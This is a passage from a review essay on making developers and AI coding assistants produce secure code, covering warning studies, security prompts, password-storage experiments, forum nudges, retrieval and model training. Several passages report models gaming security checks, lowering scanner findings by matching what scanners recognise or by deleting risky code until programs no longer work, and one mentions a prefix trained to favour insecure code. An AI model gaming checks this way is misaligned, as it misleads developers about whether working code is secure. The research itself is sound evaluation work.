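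Asking a model directly doesn't always produce a clear answer either. In *A Qualitative Study on Using ChatGPT for Software Security* (2024), researchers asked ChatGPT to assess code they knew was vulnerable. Half of its 70 answers included a request for more context, and many hinted at several possible flaws without identifying one. Such a request can be reasonable, since the danger may depend on where the input comes from, but it gives the developer nothing specific to fix.

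A model may also have learned the wrong rule, in which case asking it for a second opinion is of little use. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* reports that 32 of the 100 forum questions still had a problem after ChatGPT was pointed to individual insecure lines and asked whether they were secure. This was mostly because ChatGPT classed the CBC encryption mode as secure and gave no warning even where it was unsafe.

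All of these models are old, and newer ones can find far more flaws, as the agents did in the audit by Deng and colleagues. But the researchers had told those agents to look for flaws. We can't tell from the 2024 results whether a current assistant would mention `verify=False` to someone who only asked about stray text.

### Warnings that go to the agent

A scanner can make up for some of what a model misses. Sajadi's team took 50 of their questions in which none of the models had mentioned the flaw, added the CodeQL scanner's description of it, and gave them to GPT-4. The model addressed the flaw in 44 of the 50 cases, including 20 of the 25 with rewritten code. In the other six, it ignored CodeQL's description and just answered the question. In four cases, it discussed only security and didn't give the developer the help they had asked for.

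With an agent, this can happen before a person sees the code. Surikov built a system in which a Claude model writes a Python program, two scanners and a second model check it, and the first model rewrites it using their reports. The scanners then check the new version. Each model did the 26 tasks ten times with this system, and the table shows the results.

| Model | No findings in first draft | No findings after rewrite | Change in number of findings | Rewrites that added a new type of finding |
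|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% | 70% | −29% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 75% | −56% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35% | 65% | −56% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 67% | −69% | 18% |

The feedback helped the weaker models most. After the rewrite, Haiku's code had almost as few findings as Opus's, so a team that chooses the smaller model could regain much of the lost security by adding a scanner.

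These figures probably overstate the benefit. The scanners that supplied the reports also judged the result, so a model could do well by changing whatever the scanners recognise. When the model received only the second model's report, findings fell by 42% on average instead of 57%, and the 42% is a fairer estimate of how much safer the code became. Surikov also measured only security findings, not whether the program still worked, so a model could have lowered the count by deleting risky features.

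About one rewrite in five introduced a new type of finding. This may be partly because the system sent every program back for rewriting, even when the scanners had found nothing wrong. Each unnecessary rewrite could introduce a mistake, so a better system would send back only the programs with findings.

False alarms affect people and agents differently. Gorski and colleagues cite interviews by Johnson and colleagues in which false alarms were a major reason developers avoided static analysis tools. An agent won't switch the scanner off out of annoyance, but it may try to fix code that was never broken. One remedy is to have a model check each finding before anyone acts on it. Surikov cites a system by Agrawal and Ahi that removed 91% of false alarms this way. The system's value also depends on how many real flaws the model dismissed.

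### What makes a warning work

None of these studies changed one feature of a warning at a time, so they can't establish which features matter most. Comparing them suggests that naming a specific alternative matters more than supplying finished code. GitHub's first alerts named the version to install but left developers to install it themselves, and updates more than doubled. Preparing the change automatically had a smaller and less certain effect. In the PyCrypto experiment, most developers who fixed their code wrote their own version of the suggested line.

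The alternative has to run, though. Some of Yardim's participants tried to add a secure password library, hit a configuration error, and went back to a weaker method that needed no setup. An agent might do better because it can install the library and work through the errors itself. If a person has to do half an hour of setup before a replacement line works, they are much less likely to keep it.

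Timing matters mainly because a late warning usually reaches nobody. Most of the projects that Jallow and colleagues contacted directly corrected their code, even though they had missed the fix on the forum. An assistant can avoid this problem by showing its warning beside the suggestion. But a warning from an agent can go unread in a long log of the agent's work, so the final summary needs to include any flaw the agent can't fix.

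A developer also has to believe that the flaw is dangerous. Several of the C++ developers whom Verdi and colleagues contacted left a flaw in place because they were sure nobody could exploit it. The best way to convince such developers is to show them a working attack. Few commenters would bother to write one, but an agent that can run the program could test the attack first and include the exact request in its warning. Testing would also prevent many false alarms.

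## Does asking for security still work?

Telling developers to store passwords securely made a large difference before AI assistants, and it still did once developers had ChatGPT. Reminding the model directly about security can also help, though it helps more with simple omissions, such as missing security settings, than with flaws in a program's logic.

### Students and freelancers before assistants

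Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, gave 20 computer science students the same registration task as in the copying experiment described earlier. These students seem to be among that experiment's 40 participants. The researchers told half of the 20 students to store passwords securely. Half of each group worked with Spring, a Java framework with a ready-made function for hashing passwords.

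None of the ten students without the instruction protected the passwords, although five of them could have used Spring's function. Of the ten with the instruction, seven hashed the passwords and four scored 6 out of 7 on the scale described earlier.

Differences in security knowledge don't explain this. One student without the instruction rated their own expertise at 23 out of 28, tied for the highest in the study, and left the passwords unprotected. The student with the lowest self-rating, 8, had the instruction and scored 6 using Spring, though the registration code as a whole didn't work. In a pilot study, some students who hadn't received the instruction knew how to store passwords securely, but added this only after they had finished the task and read survey questions about password storage.

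Students may not take a laboratory exercise seriously, and many said they would have protected the passwords for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelancers for a similar job. In their first submissions, 13 of the 21 freelancers with the security instruction hashed the passwords, compared with 4 of the 21 without it. (The team left out one freelancer who suspected a study.)

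These figures count any hash as secure, and 5 of the 13 used MD5 without a salt. Of the 21 people given the instruction, 5 scored 6, compared with 2 of the 21 without it. The instruction got many more people to try, but most of those who tried used a weak method or made some other mistake.

When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plaintext, the "start-up" pointed this out and asked for secure storage. Of the 18 who got this message, 12 hashed the passwords, but only four reached 6 points. One called the job "a piece of cake" and added plain MD5 in ten minutes. Three others switched to Base64, and one of them wrongly claimed it was "very tough to decrypt".

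### The same task with ChatGPT available

Yardim and colleagues repeated both studies with AI assistants available. They tested 21 students in late 2023 and 80 freelancers in the first half of 2024, and randomly gave each person one of four instructions. Everyone could use any online source. The table shows the freelancers' first submissions, with 20 people in each group. The last two columns come from counting the individual submissions listed in the paper.

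| Instruction | Average score | Stored plaintext | Scored 6 | Used an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 17 | 0 | 15 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Both | 3.3 | 6 | 9 | 13 |

(The paper's text gives 7 plaintext submissions for the last group, but its list of submissions and its total of 41 imply 6. Some of the submissions it counts as plaintext used Base64. In one passage it also gives average first scores of 4.6 and 3.9 for the last two groups, but those are the scores after some people had resubmitted.)

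The security instruction clearly worked. Of the 40 freelancers who received it, 9 stored plaintext, compared with 32 of the 40 who didn't receive it. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so differences in skill or care are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

People instructed to use AI scored lower on average than people who weren't, both with and without the security instruction, but neither difference was statistically significant. Yardim and colleagues conclude that the AI instruction didn't weaken the security instruction. That may be true, but they chose the group size to detect large effects, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

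The paper also reports that actually using an assistant helped, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In the group with both instructions, the 13 people who used an assistant averaged 4.6 points, and the seven who didn't averaged 0.9. But the freelancers decided for themselves whether to use one. Six of the seven non-users also stored plaintext, so they followed neither instruction. Perhaps they skimmed the task description, in which case their low scores may have had little to do with AI.

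The group given only the security instruction is a better comparison, because its assistant users weren't ignoring an instruction to avoid AI. In that group, assistant users averaged 4.2 and non-users 3.7. Among people given no instruction, assistant users did slightly worse, at 1.0 compared with 1.4.

Among freelancers given the security instruction, 10 of 20 scored 6 on their first submission in the new study, compared with 5 of 21 in 2019. Assistants may partly explain the improvement. Seven of the 11 in the new study who used one scored 6, compared with three of the nine who didn't. But the new study also recruited from a different freelancing site and took place five years later, when developers could probably find better examples online.

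### Asking again after the code works

As in 2019, the researchers asked everyone who had stored plaintext to make the storage secure. Of these 41 people, 35 sent new code, and 19 reached 6 points. The average score of the group with no security instruction rose from 1.3 to 5.2, slightly above the 4.6 that the group with the instruction reached after resubmissions.

A late request can therefore work about as well as an early one, perhaps because developers who have finished the main task have time to think about security. But this request went only to people whose code had the flaw, so it was partly a warning. A manager who asks every developer to check finished code might get a weaker response, since those developers would have less reason to suspect a flaw.

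The freelancers were also poor judges of what they would have done without the instruction. Of the 40 who received it, 31 said they would have stored passwords securely anyway, but only six of the 40 who didn't receive it hashed the passwords in their first submission. If a company asks its developers whether they need security reminders, they will probably say no.

### How two students lost bcrypt

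The 21 students' results followed a similar pattern, but each group had only five or six people, so their screen recordings are more informative than their scores. Four of the five students given both instructions hashed the passwords, using code from ChatGPT. None of the five given neither instruction hashed them, but those students also didn't get the registration page to store any data.

ChatGPT first recommended bcrypt to two of those four students, but both submitted something much weaker. One had trouble importing the bcrypt library and told ChatGPT, "I cannot add libraries. How would I hash a password". ChatGPT suggested SHA-256 without a salt, which scored 2. The other asked for a version in plain Java and got SHA-256 with a random salt, which scored 5.

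ChatGPT could have recommended PBKDF2 instead of a weaker method. PBKDF2 is in Java's standard library and is deliberately slow, like bcrypt, and a third student in the same group got working PBKDF2 code from ChatGPT. The student who ended up with unsalted SHA-256 hadn't mentioned security or a salt in the new question. An instruction to the developer reaches the model only if the developer passes it on, and even one follow-up question can leave it out.

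Reminders from the assistant can fail too. A student who had only the AI instruction asked ChatGPT about checking passwords, and its suggestions included bcrypt, though the student hadn't asked about security. The student didn't see security as part of the task and used every suggestion except bcrypt, but later said they would have protected the passwords if a company had given them the task.

Newer models might give different results, since the models in Rashidi's 2026 test chose strong password hashing without being asked. But developers still seldom ask for security, as Bappy and colleagues found when they watched engineers work with a 2025 model.

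### Different ways to ask a model

If developers forget to ask, a tool or a company could add a request for secure code to every prompt. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2025) compared several wordings on 150 Python tasks that invite security mistakes. The table shows the average number of weaknesses that Bandit, a static analysis tool, found per usable program. The last column shows how many of GPT-4's 150 programs were usable.

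| Request | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Usable (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 144 |
| Write secure code | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 149 |
| The same, with measures against the weakness expected in this task | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 145 |
| The same, avoiding the top weaknesses in the CWE list | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 147 |
| The same, acting as a security expert | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 147 |
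| Write secure code, then review and improve it | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 143 |

Describing protection against the expected weakness wasn't consistently better than asking for "secure" code. It helped GPT-3 more and GPT-4 slightly more, but GPT-3.5 less, and none of these differences was statistically significant when the team compared weaknesses per line. Asking GPT-4 to avoid the top CWE weaknesses worked better than describing the expected one, and a developer can make that request without knowing which weakness to expect.

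Asking the model to review its own code worked best for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model writes a program, looks for security problems in it, and then rewrites it using its own criticism. The number of weaknesses in GPT-4's code fell from 109 to 38. Most of that drop was in findings labeled code injection (CWE-94), which fell from 54 to 3. Findings of command injection, a serious type of flaw, stayed at 20.

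GPT-4's programs were about as usable with the security requests as without them. GPT-3 produced slightly fewer usable programs with most of the requests (120 to 126, compared with 131 without them), but the expert request raised the number to 137. The researchers judged usability by reading the code, so they may have counted some programs as usable that looked complete but didn't work.

Other results from that period are mixed. In the file server test by Akhoundali and colleagues, 70% of the servers were vulnerable even when the researchers asked for a secure one. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) cites a study of five models in which security prompts changed the types of weakness but didn't significantly reduce their number. In BaxBench, a general security reminder helped reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but not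 the others. If that pattern holds, reminders may work better on today's models than on the ones Tony and colleagues tested.

### One paragraph and 400 applications

Andročec's own experiment used newer models and much larger programs. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each built 100 web applications twice, once from a written description alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. The applications ranged from a page that greets a visitor by name to platforms with several kinds of user.

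The paragraph was more specific than a general reminder. Its instructions included hashing passwords with bcrypt or Argon2, keeping users' text separate from database commands, letting people access only their own records, and keeping secret keys out of the code. It was the same for all 100 applications, so nobody had to work out which weaknesses each one was likely to have.

| Measure | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
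|---|---|---|
| Average findings per application | 20.1 | 13.5 |
| Serious findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
| Average number of libraries an application lists | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| Serious warnings about libraries | 198 | 344 |

Findings fell by about a third with both agents, and serious findings in the applications' own code fell by almost half. But most of the overall reduction came from settings a scanner can check from outside, such as security headers, which tell the browser to switch on extra protections. Nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit any of the findings. The paragraph also seemed to help complex applications less than simple ones, though the evidence is weak.

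The increase in library warnings is less alarming than it looks, because the agents added libraries to meet the new requirements and the number of serious warnings per library didn't rise. Three libraries, including bcrypt, which the paragraph had recommended, accounted for all the serious warnings that came only from newly added JavaScript libraries. These warnings concern tools that build the libraries during installation, so many may not put a running website at risk.

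Agents could often have avoided the warnings by using a different library. Among the JavaScript applications that needed one of these functions, 12 used only libraries, such as bcryptjs, that don't require the build tools. Those 12 had no serious warnings, while the other 67 averaged 5.1 each. Andročec noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and the agents had chosen the libraries themselves, so the pattern needs a proper test. But it suggests that a reminder should name a library as well as the protection required.

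The paragraph also led the agents to build features nobody had asked for. Twenty of the descriptions for JavaScript applications didn't mention users, accounts or logins. With the paragraph, 36 of the 38 comparable applications built from these descriptions included a library for logins or sessions, compared with 17 without the paragraph. An unnecessary login system gives the owner more code to maintain and more opportunities for mistakes.

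The experiment found no obvious loss of function. Eight of the 400 applications never started, five of them built without the paragraph and three with it. However, Andročec checked only that the applications ran, so the experiment would have missed an input check so strict that it rejected legitimate users. The paragraph also made the agents slower. Claude Code's median time per application rose from 180 to 350 seconds, and Codex's rose from 129 to 168.

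### Reminders inside an existing project

These gains may not carry over to work on existing software. In SusVibes, where agents add features to real projects, few solutions both worked and were secure, even though the general instructions included a security reminder. Andročec notes that hints about the specific vulnerability didn't solve the problem either.

Andročec's explanation is that a reminder can influence which settings and libraries an agent chooses for a new application. In an existing project, people have already made most of those choices, and the remaining danger is often a subtle mistake in the new feature. An agent could, for example, follow every requirement in Andročec's paragraph and still make the mistake in the Django login function described earlier.

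Andročec recommends putting security requirements in a standing instruction file, which an agent reads at the start of each task so that the developer doesn't have to repeat them. That would keep developers from forgetting the requirements, but the experiment put the paragraph directly into each prompt and gave the agent a single task. An agent might follow the same paragraph less reliably in a long file, or after hours of other work. The general instructions in SusVibes are closer to a standing file, so the poor results there are a reason for caution.

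### Teaching developers what to ask for

Developers can also learn to write better requests. In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) had 12 developers build the server side of a user-management system in Java with GPT-5.2. The developers then received training and built a second set of features. The training covered where security weaknesses arise and gave them a prompt structure that required them to specify what the code should do, which software versions it would run on, who should have access, and what security assumptions it should make.

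Two of the researchers reviewed all the code by hand. They found 162 weaknesses in code written before the training and 111 in code written after it. Critical weaknesses fell from 24 to 5. On a score that gave more weight to serious weaknesses, nine developers improved, two stayed the same and one got worse.

The training helped most where a developer could state the rule in words. Weaknesses in authorisation, such as letting one user open another's records, fell from 30 to 14. Problems with encryption and secret data fell only from 16 to 15, and weaknesses that make a system easy to overload rose from 13 to 15.

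Everyone did the training between the two rounds, and there was no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the system and the model. The researchers alternated the two sets of tasks, which rules out one set being easier as the explanation but doesn't remove the effect of practice. They also used the functional tests only to confirm that each submission was complete enough to review. The number of weaknesses could therefore have fallen because trained developers built fewer features, or features that worked less well.

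### Who benefits from a reminder

Security reminders can help even people who don't know what to ask for, contrary to a common objection. One of Yardim's students couldn't explain salting in the interview but scored 6 by copying ChatGPT's bcrypt code, which adds a salt automatically. The student with the lowest self-rated expertise in the 2017 study did equally well with Spring. Both students had the security instruction and relied on the tool for knowledge they lacked.

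The results for the 12 developers in the training study don't support the objection either. The six with less professional experience fell from an average of 14.3 weaknesses to 8.2, while the six with more fell from 12.7 to 10.3. The benefit wasn't limited to experienced developers, though the groups were too small to show that beginners gained more, and the training had taught the developers what to ask for.

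People could use Andročec's paragraph without knowing anything about security, since an expert could write it once for a whole company. Asking a model to review its own code is even simpler. The objection is more convincing for flaws that depend on the project. For example, someone has to decide which employees may read which records, and a general paragraph can't include that decision.

Knowledge also matters when judging the answer. The freelancers in Yardim's study rated their knowledge of password storage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but about half of them showed misconceptions about it. Of the 41 the researchers asked to fix plaintext passwords, six refused to change anything because they thought the passwords were already protected. Four of those six had also received the security instruction at the start, so they left the passwords in plaintext despite two requests for secure storage.

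## Can the first suggestion be made secure by ranking, defaults and training?

People who wrongly believe their code is safe won't ask for anything better. Some researchers have therefore tried to make the first suggestion secure, so that the developer doesn't have to notice a flaw or mention security. On the forum, this helped a lot with some tasks and little with others. Training has made AI assistants' code much more secure in several tests, but in some of them the code worked less often.

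### Secure alternatives on the forum page

A nudge changes how options are ordered or presented without forbidding any of them. In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used nudges to steer readers away from insecure encryption code. For 6,402 of the 6,442 insecure methods they examined (99.4%), Stack Overflow also had a secure method for the same purpose.

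To find the insecure code, the team built a better classifier than the one in the 2017 Android study, which considered only the words in a snippet. The new classifier uses a graph of which statements depend on which, and examines each call to a security library together with everything within five steps of it. It can therefore distinguish two snippets that make the same call with different inputs. For example, an initialisation vector, which makes the same message encrypt differently each time, is insecure if built from fixed text and secure if it comes from a good random-number generator.

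Two experts labelled 10,558 snippets. The team trained the classifier on 80% of the patterns in them and tested it on the rest. Its average score was 0.992, which means it rated an insecure pattern as riskier than a secure one about 99% of the time.

On the modified site, an insecure snippet has a warning around it, a note pointing to the flawed line, and a list of similar posts with secure code. Secure snippets appear in a green box. If someone copies insecure code anyway, the rest of the page blurs as a reminder. The design also moves posts with only secure code to the top of the forum's search results, but the paper doesn't list this among the features switched on in its experiment. The experiment therefore mainly tested warnings, recommendations and reminders.

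The 27 participants, mostly students, had an hour for five Java tasks. Sixteen used the modified site and 11 used the ordinary one. The changes helped most with creating an encryption key, where 84.6% of solutions were secure with the modified site and 40.0% with the ordinary one. For certificate checks, 76.9% and 33.3% were secure. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for both tasks, but the percentages appear to represent 11 of 13 solutions against 4 of 10, and 10 of 13 against 3 of 9. A chi-squared test on those counts gives p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The modified site didn't make solutions less likely to work.

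In two other tasks, fewer than half of the solutions were secure even with the nudges. Four people copied an insecure initialisation vector from a snippet that the classifier had wrongly recommended. Others combined two secure snippets into an insecure program, for example by filling the vector from an empty array. In the task of choosing a protocol version for the encrypted connection, every insecure solution came from a snippet that the site had clearly marked as insecure.

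Participants rarely used the recommendations, clicking only 22 of the links. The reminder seems to have mattered more. Both groups copied about the same ratio of insecure to secure snippets, but people who saw the reminder tended to discard the insecure ones instead of pasting them into their solutions.

### Secure pages at the top of a search

Most developers reach the forum through a search engine, so Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags reordered Google's results without any visible warning in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (2021).

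In the first part of the study, 192 developers searched for help with encryption tasks. With Google's ordinary ranking, the top three results had a 22.8% chance of including an insecure Stack Overflow page and a 9.2% chance of including a secure one. The top three results received 79% of the clicks.

The team then used Google's customisable search service to push insecure Stack Overflow pages down and secure ones up. Pages with a complete secure example got the largest boost, because incomplete ones can lead to another search. For example, a snippet that encrypts text with an existing key may be secure, but a developer who has to create the key must search again and may find less secure code. With the new ranking, insecure pages almost disappeared from the top three results.

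In the main experiment, 218 developers solved three small tasks with either the ordinary or the re-ranked search. Of the clicks on pages with a security label, about 84% went to insecure pages in the ordinary group, compared with about a third in the re-ranked group.

The code changed much less. With the re-ranked search, people who searched more than the median submitted an average of 1.9 secure solutions out of three. The average was about 1.6 for people who searched less, and for everyone in the ordinary group. The two groups didn't differ significantly overall, so the abstract's claim that people using the modified search submitted more secure results is too strong. Participants chose how much to search, so the frequent searchers may have done better because they were more careful. But frequent searchers did no better in the ordinary group, which is some evidence that the new ranking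 helped.

Light searchers with the re-ranked results also submitted slightly less working code, about 2.35 working solutions out of three compared with 2.5. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to an uneven split of participants, which is plausible because people who hardly used the search engine can't have been much affected by its ranking. Frequent searchers with the re-ranked results submitted 2.58 working solutions, slightly more than the ordinary group.

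### Choosing among a model's answers

A chat assistant usually shows one answer, but it could generate several in the background, check them and show the safest. If each answer has an independent chance *p* of being insecure, the chance that all *n* are insecure is $p^n$. If *p* is 40% and *n* is 5, that chance is about 1%.

Real answers from one model aren't independent, though. If the model always fails on 40% of tasks and never fails on the others, five answers are no better than one. In the file server test by Akhoundali and colleagues, GPT-3.5 never wrote a secure server, so ranking its answers would not have helped. Ranking works best on tasks where the model's answers vary, and only if the checker can recognise the secure one.

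A related method, described in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024), changes how the model picks each token as it writes, so that the resulting code meets set conditions. For example, C code that writes text into memory might have to use `snprintf`, which takes a maximum length.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, tested this method on 1,140 Python tasks. The share of programs that both worked and had no detected flaw rose clearly for two of the five open models but fell for two others. The test favoured the method, because the researchers chose the conditions after scanning the original code for flaws, which a developer asking for new code can't do.

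### Giving the model vetted examples

Retrieval is the AI counterpart to the modified forum's recommended snippets. The system searches a collection of trusted material and adds what it finds to the model's prompt.

*SOSecure* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2025) draws on a collection of Stack Overflow answers with comments that mention security. After a model writes some code, the system finds answers with similar code, shows them and their comments to the model, and asks whether to change the code. On three sets of programs, this fixed 71.7%, 91.3% and 96.7% of the security flaws, compared with 49.1%, 56.5% and 37.5% when the same model reviewed the code without the forum discussions.

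Some of these fixes may be less complete than the figures suggest. In the paper's main example, a website takes a command from a visitor and runs it with `shell=True`. A forum comment warns against this setting, and the model removes it, so an attacker can no longer add a second command to the first. But visitors still choose the first command, so they can run almost any program on the server. This danger comes from the design itself, since the original request was for a website that runs visitors' commands.

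SOSecure also depends on people continuing to write comments on Stack Overflow. Because people post so few new questions there, it will find fewer warnings about new libraries.

In *RESCUE*, Shi and Zhang (2025) used 704 known vulnerabilities and their fixes instead. A model summarises the fixes for each type of weakness as short guidelines, and another program cuts the examples to the lines relevant to security. For each request, the model first writes a draft and predicts what could go wrong, and the system uses both to search the collection. The share of code that was both working and secure rose for all six models tested, by 2.5 to 13.6 percentage points.

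Preparing the fixes made most of the difference. When given the raw fixes instead of the guidelines and shortened examples, two of the three models tested did worse than with no help. Shi and Zhang think unrelated code in the raw fixes distracted the models. A forum answer written for someone else's program can cause the same problem.

Newer systems combine retrieval with tests. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes SecGent, which looks up relevant CWE entries, writes the code, and tests it for both function and security. On open-weight models, SecGent produced 15.5% more working, secure code than ordinary retrieval. It also beat Claude Code given a security-focused prompt by just over 6%. Repairs based on the test results helped mainly by making broken programs work again.

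### Libraries with fewer wrong choices

A secure default protects developers who never think about the choice. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 256 Python developers to one of five encryption libraries. Three (cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl) had simple interfaces that made most decisions for the developer. The other two were PyCrypto, the most popular at the time, and M2Crypto.

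PyCrypto users had many chances to make insecure choices. If they didn't name an encryption mode, the library used the same weak, block-by-block default as Java. Eleven of them chose DES, an obsolete cipher, and nine of those mentioned blog or Stack Overflow posts that contained insecure code. Users of the simple libraries had no cipher to choose. For basic encryption tasks, the odds that working code was secure were 11 to 25 times higher with those libraries than with PyCrypto.

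But a simple interface didn't guarantee that people could use the library. Keyczar's users wrote the most secure code, though its documentation was among the worst. According to the paper's figures, they got only 23 of their 91 tasks working, and 18 of those 23 solutions were secure. People who pasted in code from elsewhere were much more likely to get a task working, so when a library lacks good examples, its users go back to copying from forums.

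Missing features also caused insecure code. Keyczar and PyNaCl had no built-in way to protect a stored key with a password, so developers had to devise their own, and many did it badly. The simple part of cryptography.io covered basic encryption, but for harder tasks developers had to use a lower-level part and make more decisions themselves. The odds of secure code were 19 times those with PyCrypto when developers used the simple part, but only about 1.5 times when they needed the lower-level part.

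A web framework can apply defaults to a whole application. Acar and colleagues cite work by Finifter, Wagner and Prechelt, who found that a framework's automatic protections improved security, but that developers easily forgot protections they had to apply themselves. The same thing happened with Spring's password function in the 2017 student study.

An assistant can also fail to use a safe function that is available. In the tests by Morkonda and colleagues, only one model used the ready-made function for serving files, so only that model's program had its protection.

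Automatic protection is more dependable because the model doesn't have to add a defense itself. Django's page templates, for example, convert special characters in a user's text so that the browser won't run the text as a script. An assistant's code gets this protection when it uses the templates in the usual way, but not when it builds the page from pieces of text itself or marks the user's text as safe.

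### Training a model to write secure code

The most direct way to change a model's default is to train it. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) presented an early example, SVEN. SVEN leaves the original model unchanged and adds a prefix, a short series of trained numbers that influences everything the model writes afterwards.

They trained the prefix on about 1,600 programs from before and after real security fixes. On the lines that a fix had changed, training made the secure version more likely than the insecure one. On all other lines, it penalised any departure from the original model's predictions, to preserve the model's ability to program. With a small model called CodeGen, the share of secure code rose from 59.1% to 92.3%. A prefix trained the same way to favour insecure code cut the original share to 36.8%.

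SVEN seemed to cost almost nothing in function, but He and Vechev measured security and function on different tasks. A developer needs both in the same program:

$$\text{working and secure} = \text{working} \times \text{secure share of working code}$$

SVEN looked much worse when *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* checked the same code for both security and whether it worked. In one cross-site scripting task, all of SVEN's code counted as secure, compared with 22.8% of the original model's, but only 4% was both secure and working, compared with 18% for the original. In 11 of the 33 tasks on types of weakness SVEN had trained on, its code was at least as secure as the original model's, but less of it was both secure and working.

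Dai and colleagues found out why by reading some of the code. In 69 cases, SVEN had made an insecure program secure but stopped it from working, and in about three-quarters of these it had done so by removing the risky code. Other methods did this too. In one case, constrained decoding left only the imports and the function's name, which still counted as secure.

Shi and Zhang's comparison shows how much the trade-off varies. The table gives their results for one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 94 security-related tasks.

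| Method | Secure | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 83.3% | 51.2% |
| Similar secure examples in the prompt | 65.6% | 79.8% | 54.9% |
| Guidelines and shortened examples (RESCUE) | 72.1% | 86.2% | 64.8% |
| Rewriting after a scan | 68.1% | 77.7% | 51.4% |
| Rewriting after criticism from other models | 84.1% | 48.5% | 41.9% |
| A small security model that influences each token | 64.6% | 82.8% | 52.8% |
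| Further training on secure code | 74.0% | 75.1% | 56.5% |

The method with the highest security score produced the least usable code. RESCUE did best overall in this comparison, though its own developers ran the tests.

### Training models to reason about security

Evaluations of newer methods usually count only code that both works and is secure. SecPI (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models to look for possible weaknesses without being asked.

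The researchers took 1,327 security-relevant problems from an ordinary collection of programming tasks. They had a stronger model solve each one, with detailed instructions to list possible CWE weaknesses, consider which ones applied, and fix the code. They then trained the smaller model on this reasoning but left out the instructions, so it would learn to reason this way by default. The whole process cost less than $100 for a model with 32 billion parameters.

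In one example, the model has to write a function that welcomes a user by name on a web page. The original model, QwQ 32B, inserts the name directly, which allows cross-site scripting. When someone asks it to write secure code, it removes spaces around the name, which doesn't prevent the attack. After the training, it identifies the attack and converts the dangerous characters.

After the training, the share of QwQ's code that both worked and was secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2% on CWEval, a benchmark of short tasks, but only from about 18% to 22.0% on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications. Across four models, this share rose by an average of 9.3 points on CWEval and 2.3 on BaxBench, although the share of working code that was secure rose by about 23 points on both. The smaller gain on BaxBench suggests that few of the applications worked in the first place, that fewer worked after the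 training, or both.

On ordinary programming problems, the models did between 2% better and 6.8% worse after training. A security reminder in the prompt lowered the results of two OpenAI models by similar amounts, 4.1% for o4-mini and 6.2% for o3. Training therefore doesn't seem to hurt performance much more than a reminder does, and it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to add one.

The training also helped with kinds of flaws it didn't cover. After training only on injection flaws, QwQ wrote more working, secure code on tasks involving memory errors. The gain was 8.9 points in the paper's table, though the abstract gives 9.9.

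Other recent papers report gains too. A task vector is the difference between a model's internal numbers before and after training on some task, and adding it to a model can transfer what the training taught. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) used task vectors to raise the share of working, secure code by 2.1 to 36.0 points across six models. *DeepGuard* (2026) reports 80.8% on one small model, compared with 70.5% for SVEN. It also kept most of the models' programming ability. But *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) found that two methods of directly editing a model still noticeably reduced the share of code that worked.

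Most of these experiments used small or fairly old open-weight models. Companies may already train their best models in similar ways. That could explain some of the improvement Endor Labs measured during 2026, but its benchmark can't show the cause.

### Removing bad examples

Another option is to remove insecure code before training, which nearly halved the security findings in the experiment by Improta and colleagues. The earlier example of MD5 and bcrypt shows why filtering may need to be thorough. If a fraction *f* of the examples is insecure and the filter catches a share *c* of those, the fraction left is

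$$f' = \frac{f(1-c)}{1-fc}$$

If 70% of the examples use MD5, the rest use bcrypt, and the filter catches half of the MD5 examples, about 54% of the remaining examples still use MD5. A model that always takes the most probable continuation will suggest MD5 as often as before. Once the filter catches more than 57% of the MD5 examples, bcrypt becomes the majority and the model switches to it completely. A model that samples continuations in proportion to their probability improves more gradually.

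A filter also can't add secure examples that don't exist. If nearly every file server in the training data lacks the check for path traversal, removing the insecure servers leaves the model with few to learn from. Real security fixes help more in such cases because each one shows both the mistake and the correction, but they need careful selection. He and Vechev got better results from their 1,600 programs than from a set about 19 times larger that they hadn't checked by hand, because many supposed security fixes also contain unrelated changes.

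### How much code each remedy reaches

A remedy that works well may still prevent few flaws if it reaches few developers. If it reaches a share *r* of security-relevant tasks and prevents a share *e* of the flaws in them, the total number of flaws falls by *r* × *e*, assuming that flaws are equally common in all tasks. With made-up figures, a re-ranked search that reaches 10% of tasks and prevents 60% of their flaws would reduce the total by 6%, while a change to a popular model that reaches 80% of tasks and prevents only 20% of their flaws would reduce it by 16%.

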